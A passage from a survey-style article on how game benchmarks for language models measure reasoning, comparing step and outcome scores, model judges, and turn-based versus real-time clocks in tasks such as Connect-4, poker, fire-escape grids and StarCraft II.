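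Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best step score in Pong, 0.97, but an outcome score of only 0.12. Lin and colleagues watched recordings of its matches and found that Claude predicted the ball's position correctly but kept trying to centre its paddle exactly on the ball. Because the game skips frames, exact centring was sometimes impossible, so the paddle moved back and forth near the target and occasionally missed.

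This shows that the method scores what the model works out before a move but not the move itself. The omission matters little in tic-tac-toe, because a player who sees that the opponent is about to complete a line knows what to do, but it matters more in Pong and poker.

Averages can also hide a serious error. In Texas hold'em, Llama 3.1 70B had a fair step score of 0.47 but an outcome score of −0.23. When it misjudged its hand, for example by mistaking two pair for a full house, it tended to bet aggressively and lose all its chips. The step score counts that error the same as a harmless one, whereas regret would weight it by the size of the loss.

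DeepSeek-R1 shows the opposite pattern. Lin and colleagues added five newer models in Connect-4 after the main tournament:

| Model | Step score in Connect-4 |
|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 0.873 |
| o1-preview | 0.854 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.396 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.253 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.176 |

Despite its low step score, DeepSeek-R1 beat Gemini 2.0 Pro 7–3, drew 8–8 with o1-preview and lost only 10–6 to o3-mini. Lin and colleagues explain that DeepSeek-R1 often hesitated, started again and failed to give the intermediate answers in the required form. For this model, the step score mostly measured whether it followed the instructions. A benchmark could report missing answers separately from wrong ones, so that formatting failures aren't mistaken for misreadings of the board.

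### Perceiving, predicting and deciding in a fire

GAMEBoT doesn't correct a wrong intermediate answer, so an early error can cause later ones. *FD-Bench* (Zhu, Zheng and Jin, 2025) avoids this by giving the model the correct answers to all earlier stages before testing the next. The task is to plan a path out of a burning room on a grid. The benchmark has 500 rooms and 3,000 prompts. Each prompt shows six rounds of the fire spreading, along with moving obstacles and distractions such as mice and dust.

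The model must first identify what is changing and by what rule, then predict the coming rounds, and finally plan a path. A search program calculates the shortest safe path, so the model's path can be compared with an exact answer. Claude 3 Sonnet checks the rules that the tested models describe in their own words, and people reviewed a sample of its judgements.

| Test, with scores in percent | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
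|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the changes that matter | 90.0 | 81.2 | 73.1 | 71.0 |
| Work out the fire's rule | 21.0 | 11.8 | 2.8 | 14.8 |
| Predict the fire for three rounds, given the rule | 38.3 | 40.4 | 23.1 | 22.7 |
| Find a safe path, given the correct predictions | 13.4 | 14.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Do the whole task unaided | 8.8 | 12.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Do the whole task in a room that doesn't change | 74.8 | 80.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

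In changing rooms, the models apparently struggled to plan a path around a moving hazard, even when they knew where it would be. Giving GPT-4o mini the correct predictions raised its success rate only from 12.0% to 14.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the difficulty of working out complex rules and predicting several steps ahead, but if prediction were the main obstacle, removing it should have helped far more. Part of the difficulty may be longer paths, because the researchers kept only rooms in which the fire changes the length of the shortest route.

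Zhu and colleagues also report that a prompt with the same three stages raised GPT-4's success rate on the easiest rooms from 8.8% to 13.4%. GPT-4 also scored 13.4% when it received the correct predictions, and it found the shortest path 9.6% of the time in both cases. If the figures come from the same runs, the improvement came from the correct predictions and not from the prompt's structure.

The two weaker models in the table failed almost every room, even without changes. GPT-4o mini solved four fifths of the unchanged rooms, so the weaker models may have failed partly because of how they wrote down their paths. The separate stages still make FD-Bench more informative than a success rate alone, and they let a reader use the researchers' own data to question their explanation.

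### A language model as the judge

Rule-based checks work only for questions that a program can answer. To study reasoning more broadly, researchers often ask another language model to grade it. GENSTRAT has the largest set of graded traces among these benchmarks, with 9,778, each a record of a model's visible reasoning before a move.

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, received the rulebook, the player's prompt, its full response and its chosen action. It rated the player's thinking about the opponent, use of private information and planning depth, each from 0 to 3. For planning, 0 means the player considered only the current move, 1 that it mentioned future turns, 2 that it considered one "if this happens" branch, and 3 that it considered several. The judge did not rate the quality of the move.

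The players barely adjusted their reasoning to the game. Thinking about the opponent was the only kind of reasoning that increased with the game property it was supposed to match, and it rose by only 0.04 points per standard deviation. Even so, as described earlier, planning and attention to private information helped more in the games that required them most, while thinking about the opponent did not.

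To check whether these results depended on the judge, Shadarevian and colleagues had four judges from three model families grade the same 869 traces. All four reproduced the pattern and ranked the 13 model variants in almost the same order. Judges from different families agreed as closely as judges from the same family, so favouritism towards related models is an unlikely explanation.

The results depended more on the choice of game measures than on the choice of judge. Neither link was statistically significant when the researchers used their earlier measures of game complexity. The planning result remained significant after they adjusted for game size, but only just (p = 0.046).

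Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right. All four may reward text that sounds like planning, and a trace with three branches could get full marks even if the player miscalculated every branch. As Shadarevian and colleagues acknowledge, a player may also write a lot about its cards because those cards decide the deal, in which case the situation explains both the reasoning and the result.

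GENSTRAT's regret scores avoid most of these problems because they use a calculated reference. Researchers could combine the two methods on solved games by comparing a trace's rating with the regret of the same move instead of with the final chip count. This would remove the luck of the cards from the comparison and could show whether deeper planning goes with better decisions or only with longer explanations.

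### Does the written reasoning cause the move?

Grading a model's stated reasons helps judge its decisions only if those reasons are connected to the decisions. M3-Bench avoids this issue by claiming to measure only stated reasoning. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that writing out reasons often affects how a model plays, but that the text can still poorly describe how the model chose.

Lin and colleagues had models play against copies of themselves with different prompts. GPT-4o with GAMEBoT's prompt won 18 of 20 games of tic-tac-toe and 15 of 20 games of Connect-4 against a copy that wrote down only its moves. All five models tested did better with the longer prompt in both games, but that prompt also contains strategic advice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GAMEBoT's prompt tied 10–10 in Connect-4 against a copy told only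 to think step by step.

Shadarevian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in four model families, using the same deals and opponents. All four earned more chips at higher effort, with gains of 0.06 to 0.53 per game, but only the largest gain was statistically significant, and it came from three games. This is some evidence that reasoning helps, though a model could benefit from extra computation without describing its decision accurately.

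DeepSeek-R1 played Connect-4 well while often leaving out the answers it was supposed to base its moves on, so those answers can't explain its strength. Its longer, disorganised reasoning may have contributed, but GAMEBoT didn't score that reasoning.

A model's written reasoning and its behaviour can also differ when it should play randomly. In GENSTRAT's three-card game, GPT-6 Astra correctly derives in its reasoning how often to bluff with the jack. Yet in situations where the equilibrium requires choosing between actions at random, Astra gave the same answer to ten identical prompts 91% of the time. Researchers have to repeat the decision to detect this, because a single bluff could be either a random choice or a fixed habit.

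Researchers can test a stated reason directly by changing it and checking whether the decision changes too. DeepSeek V3.1's play in the same three-card game would be a good candidate. Holding the queen, it called every bet, and in its trace it assumed that the opponent was equally likely to hold the jack or the king. Under that assumption calling is correct, since the queen breaks even when the chance of a jack is about 41%. But opponents who bet in the tournament almost always had the king. Researchers could add to the prompt that this opponent never bluffs. If DeepSeek still called, its calculation was probably not the reason for the call.

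## Turn-based and real-time play: does the world wait for the model?

In most of the benchmarks described so far, a model can reason for as long as it likes before each move, because the environment waits for its answer. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, describe the alternative with one number, the update interval Δ. The environment changes every Δ, whether or not the model has finished:

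a_t = the model's action if it is ready within Δ, otherwise no action

s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)

A smaller Δ means more time pressure. If Δ is longer than the model ever needs, the loop behaves exactly like a turn-based one.

### Three meanings of "real-time"

Researchers use the term for at least three different things, which the kitchen with the running tap can illustrate.

| Meaning | In the kitchen | Cost of a slow answer |
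|---|---|---|
| Running clock: the state changes while the model thinks | The sink keeps filling while the model decides what to do | The sink may overflow |
| Immediate feedback: the environment replies to each action at once | The model writes "open cupboard" and straight away reads what is inside | None |
| Paused real-time game: people play against the clock, but the program stops the game for the model | The water stops in mid-air until the model answers | None |

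A benchmark penalizes slow thinking only if its clock keeps running while the model thinks, so simulated time isn't enough. *ARE* (2025) gives the example of Vending-Bench, in which an agent deals with customers over many simulated days. Time advances only when the agent acts, and new purchases arrive in one batch each simulated morning.

### Checking the marks

In the first version of their comparison table, Tang and colleagues gave AgentBench, AgentGym and their own DSGBench a yes for "real-time and turn-based".

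AgentBench's Linux tasks come closest to real-time play, because background programs keep running while the model thinks. But the tasks involve things like finding or changing files, and AgentBench limits the number of turns rather than the time, so a correct answer after a minute scores the same as one after a second.

AgentGym's mark may come from its own description. Xi and colleagues use "real-time" to describe immediate feedback, where the agent acts in live environments and gets an observation after each action, instead of learning only from recorded trajectories. In AgentGym's science experiments, water takes several steps to boil, but those steps pass only when the agent acts or chooses to wait. AgentBoard uses the same science experiments but is marked "no".

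SmartPlay is correctly listed as not real-time, although two of its games, Minecraft and Crafter, look fast. Minecraft updates 20 times a second when people play it, and Crafter has zombies that chase the player. In SmartPlay, both games advance one step per action, so neither world changes while the model reasons.

The yes for AgentBench and AgentGym is therefore unjustified if the column records whether the clock keeps running. If it records whether feedback is immediate, nearly every benchmark in the table should get a yes.

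### DSGBench's two modes

DSGBench has a better claim to testing real-time play, because Tang and colleagues list both synchronous and asynchronous scenarios. They don't define the terms, but normally a synchronous game waits for the player and an asynchronous one keeps running. StarCraft II has three kinds of scenario, each in both modes. Street Fighter III has an asynchronous "fast-paced" scenario and a synchronous one.

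Their score for real-time decision-making uses two StarCraft II statistics:

APM = actions / minutes of game time

EPM = effective actions / minutes of game time

APM counts actions per minute of game time, and the StarCraft prompt asks for five actions per reply. If a synchronous game advances five seconds after each reply, every model gets 12 replies and 60 actions per minute of game time, whether it takes two seconds or two minutes to answer. In an asynchronous game, a model that answers every two seconds gets 150 actions per minute, and one that answers every 20 seconds gets 15. APM therefore measures speed only in asynchronous games, but the real-time score uses StarCraft scenarios in both modes.

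More actions aren't necessarily better, either. One of the 72 possible actions is an "empty action", which does nothing. EPM presumably excludes it, but the paper doesn't explain what makes an action effective.

For Street Fighter III, the score uses the share of attacks that hit, the share of super moves that hit, and the change in the player's health per second. A slow loss can score better on this last measure than a quick win. A player who wins in 20 seconds while losing 60 points of health has a rate of −3, which is worse than the −2 of a player who loses all 160 points over 80 seconds.

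Tang and colleagues also estimate how many hours each model needed for each game. The table sets their estimates beside the real-time scores.

| Model | Real-time score | Hours for StarCraft II | Hours for Street Fighter III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.4 | 180 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.3 | 100 | 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5 | 75 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 47.0 | 120 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 40.5 | 90 | 20 |
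| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 | none | 15 |

Tang and colleagues credit Llama-3.1-70B with superior performance in games where fast decisions matter most. Yet it took the longest to play StarCraft II, twice as long as GPT-4o. Longer games could account for some of the extra time, but the slowest StarCraft player should not normally rank first on a score that rewards fast decisions.

The estimated hours also suggest that the game often waited for the model. StarCraft games in DSGBench average 450 rounds. If the estimate covers ten matches in each of the six scenarios, with one answer per round, GPT-4o took about 12 seconds per answer. At that pace, a game that kept running while the model answered would last about 90 minutes, but Tang and colleagues label a position after 13 minutes as "mid-to-late game".

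### A ten-second answer in StarCraft II

StarCraft II advances 22.4 steps per second at "Faster", the speed used in competitive play. If a model takes ten seconds to answer, the game advances 224 steps. In that time, a Zergling (a small, fast attacker) can run about 40 map squares, and a base can nearly finish training a new worker. The model's order to defend the front entrance may arrive after the enemy has gone round the back.

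In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured 0.0473 seconds per token on DeepSeek's own service. At that speed, a model can generate about 210 tokens in ten seconds, or one substantial paragraph. Generating 4,000 tokens of reasoning takes just over three minutes, during which StarCraft II advances more than 4,200 steps.

The delay depends on the service running the model as well as on the model itself. The same model would take 20 seconds to write a 400-token answer on a service that produces 20 tokens per second, but 2 seconds on one that produces 200.

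| Service | Time to answer | Steps that pass in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 20 seconds | 448 |
| 200 tokens per second | 2 seconds | 45 |

The same decision may win on one service and lose on the other. Any test on a live clock has this confound, because the score mixes the quality of the model's decisions with hardware speed, queue length and network quality. Tang and colleagues ran DSGBench on a computer with a powerful graphics card, but they called every model through an outside service, so the card didn't affect how fast the models answered. Their asynchronous results for Llama-3.1-70B reflect that model's performance on one company's servers at one time.

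An agent's speed also depends on the program around the model. In *Beyond Scaling*, Li and colleagues let an agent bundle several commands into one message, which reduces the time lost to sending requests. An agent using the same model without that option would be slower.

### Three ways to run the clock

The simplest way for a benchmark to deal with this confound is to accept it and let the game run on a live clock. The result is realistic for that exact set-up, but another team may not be able to reproduce it.

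Wen et al. and Schneider et al. measure time in tokens instead of seconds. The environment advances after the model has produced a set number of tokens, so hardware has no effect. In Wen et al.'s experiments, running time rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of tokens, which supports using the method to compare agent designs on the same model. It is less suitable for comparing models, because a small model may produce tokens many times faster than a large one, and counting tokens hides that advantage. Models also divide text into tokens differently, and Wen et al. warn that comparisons between models may be unfair.

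A compromise is to pause the game, measure how long the model takes, and then advance the game by that long before carrying out the action. *OmniGameArena* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, does this. It leaves out agents whose timings include queues, network transfer or repeated requests, since those delays don't come from the model. *System1-Arena* (2026) also adds each model's measured delay to its environments. The hardware still affects the result, but researchers can see the delay and rerun the test with a different delay.

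Counting models' thinking time as game time can make a contest less informative. In one set of *OmniGameArena*'s matches, each player completed about 18 actions per game, compared with about 42 when thinking time didn't count. Scores were low and many games ended in a draw, so researchers would need more matches to tell two models apart.

### What time pressure does to a score

Wen and colleagues built three small games with a token clock. In Freeway, the agent crosses a road between moving cars. In Snake, it eats apples that disappear after a while. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a scripted partner that doesn't wait. If the agent has no action ready, it keeps moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and stands still in Overcooked. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each result is an average over 32 runs.

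The study compared a planning agent using DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, with a reactive agent using DeepSeek V3 with a limit on the length of its answers. As the interval shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05. Its plans were often good but out of date. In one Snake game, it crashed into a wall because the snake had moved while the agent was planning. The reactive agent responded in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder.

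A third design, AgileThinker, runs both models at once. The quick one reads the slow one's unfinished reasoning and chooses an action before each deadline. Wen and colleagues also tested all three designs on a real clock, with one game step every six minutes:

| Design | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning agent | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
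| Both at once (AgileThinker) | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

AgileThinker also uses more computation per step because it runs two models, so not all of its advantage comes from sharing the reasoning. The snake moves only once every six minutes, a pace a person could easily handle. These tests measure whether a model that reasons at length can act before a deadline, and they are weak evidence of how it would cope with a fast game.

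Schneider and colleagues used much shorter intervals, from 400 tokens down to 50, and tested whether a model can learn to handle them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Snake and Frogger (another game about crossing a road). The table shows the average reward in new layouts of the Snake tasks used in training. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Training | 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
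|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based games | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Real-time games | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New observations arrive during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Time pressure increases gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The model that had practised only turn-based play did very poorly under time pressure. With all three changes, it mostly kept its score. On a Snake task that it hadn't trained on, the final version scored 0.89 at 200 tokens and 0.60 at 50. Knowing when to stop thinking is apparently a separate skill that turn-based benchmarks don't test. A version that never reasoned was unaffected by time pressure but earned low rewards throughout, so replying quickly wasn't enough.

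Time pressure also matters outside games. *Gaia2* (2026) from Meta tests assistants in simulated apps such as email and shopping, where events happen whether or not the agent acts. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42%, but failed the time-sensitive tasks. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but the result shows that the model with the best average score can still be weak at tasks that matter for some jobs.

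### StarCraft without a stopwatch

A StarCraft benchmark can focus on strategy rather than speed. *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 12 short StarCraft II scenarios based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of ruses. In one, 14 enemy units attack the player's undefended base, and the player's seven soldiers are too far away to save it. The solution is to threaten the enemy's base, which makes the attackers turn back and arrive in small groups that the soldiers can defeat one after another.

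Hong and colleagues ran 432 trials with four language models, and the models won three. The prompt contained the expected solution in 144 of the trials, but the models won only one of those, so not knowing the plan can't be the main problem. After training on each scenario, the best of 21 reinforcement-learning methods won at least 82% of its games in five of the scenarios, so a machine can win them.

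Slow answers could be part of the explanation, but Hong and colleagues don't say whether the game waits for the model. In one scenario, GPT-5 opened and closed a barrier several times within a few seconds of game time. Unless it gave several of those orders in one reply, the game probably waited. Hong and colleagues suggest three other causes: the difficulty of coordinating many steps, information lost in translating between the game and text, and the models' errors.

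Hong and colleagues reject actions per minute (APM) as a measure because it suits full matches better than short scenarios. They instead measure things like damage to the main target and the share of units that survive. Counting actions would also be misleading in the barrier scenario. A human expert used special abilities twice per game, opening the barrier once and closing it once to trap the enemy. The language models used them between 18 and 78 times, so a count of actions would make them look far better than the expert.

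### Doing the thinking before the game

A model can avoid the game's time pressure by writing a program that plays for it. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) test this with a protocol called Gauntlet. A coding agent receives a description of a game, access to its controls and an empty file. The instructions mention no time limit, although Huang and Xiao cut off some long sessions. The finished program then plays new games without calling the model.

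In StarCraft II, each program plays 16 games against a built-in computer player. At the "Elite" level, Claude Opus 4.8's programs won no games, Claude Fable 5's won 59% on average, and GPT-6 Astra's three programs won 12, 16 and 16 games. Against the hardest built-in player, which has unfair advantages, Fable 5's programs won no games and Astra's won 16, 5 and 12.

These programs can respond faster than any language model could. Huang and Xiao mention a limit of 48,000 steps per game, or about 36 minutes at "Faster" speed. A model that needed ten seconds per answer would make 214 decisions in that time, whereas a program can consider its next action at every step.

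Gauntlet measures the ability to program and to run good experiments. In one session, the agent noticed that a game it had won had almost run out of time. It found that its army was wandering because it had no record of where the enemy's buildings were. It added a systematic search, and the next test took 67% fewer steps. Another agent spent about 190 hours on Civilization, tried around 300 versions, and ended with a program that lost all 16 games.

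The results are much weaker evidence of how the model itself would react to a surprise, because the model is not involved when the surprise happens. The programs can also be narrow. Those that Astra developed against the Elite player won at most one of six games at the hardest level. The built-in players are also fixed, so they don't adapt to exploit a program's weaknesses. Human-written bots are a harder test, and Astra lost heavily to the best of them in StarSkirmish Bench.

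The speed of the model's servers matters less in Gauntlet than in live play, because it doesn't affect the games the finished program plays. It can still affect how much work an agent gets done before the researchers end a session. This effect is probably larger in StarSkirmish Bench, where a model on slow servers may fit fewer practice games into its one hour.

Wen and colleagues also had DeepSeek R1 write short programs during play. The programs helped in Freeway, where a simple algorithm works, but in Snake and Overcooked they did worse than choosing actions directly. The two studies don't conflict, because R1 had to write its code while the clock was running and Astra could practise first.

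### Choosing between the two

A turn-based test is the better choice for most research on reasoning because it separates the quality of a decision from the speed of the servers. Another team can repeat it years later on faster hardware without changing what the score means. It also suits many real tasks, since someone who asks an agent to plan a journey or repair a program usually cares much more about the answer than about a 30-second delay.

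A timed test is necessary when delay is part of the task. As an extreme example, *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) uses trading data in which a gap between buying and selling prices can shrink within milliseconds as other traders react. According to *System1-Arena*'s summary, choosing a model's size and numerical precision to fit the available time improved results in both a trading simulation and a fighting game. The most capable model may therefore be the wrong one to use when time is limited.

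But a timed score applies only to the speed at which the environment ran. Wen and colleagues' planning agent does very well when the environment allows 32,000 tokens per step and very badly when it allows 4,000. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) therefore runs the same agents on the same tasks at different speeds and scores their progress from 0 to 100. Readers can use the result for the speed closest to their intended use and see how much a faster service would help.
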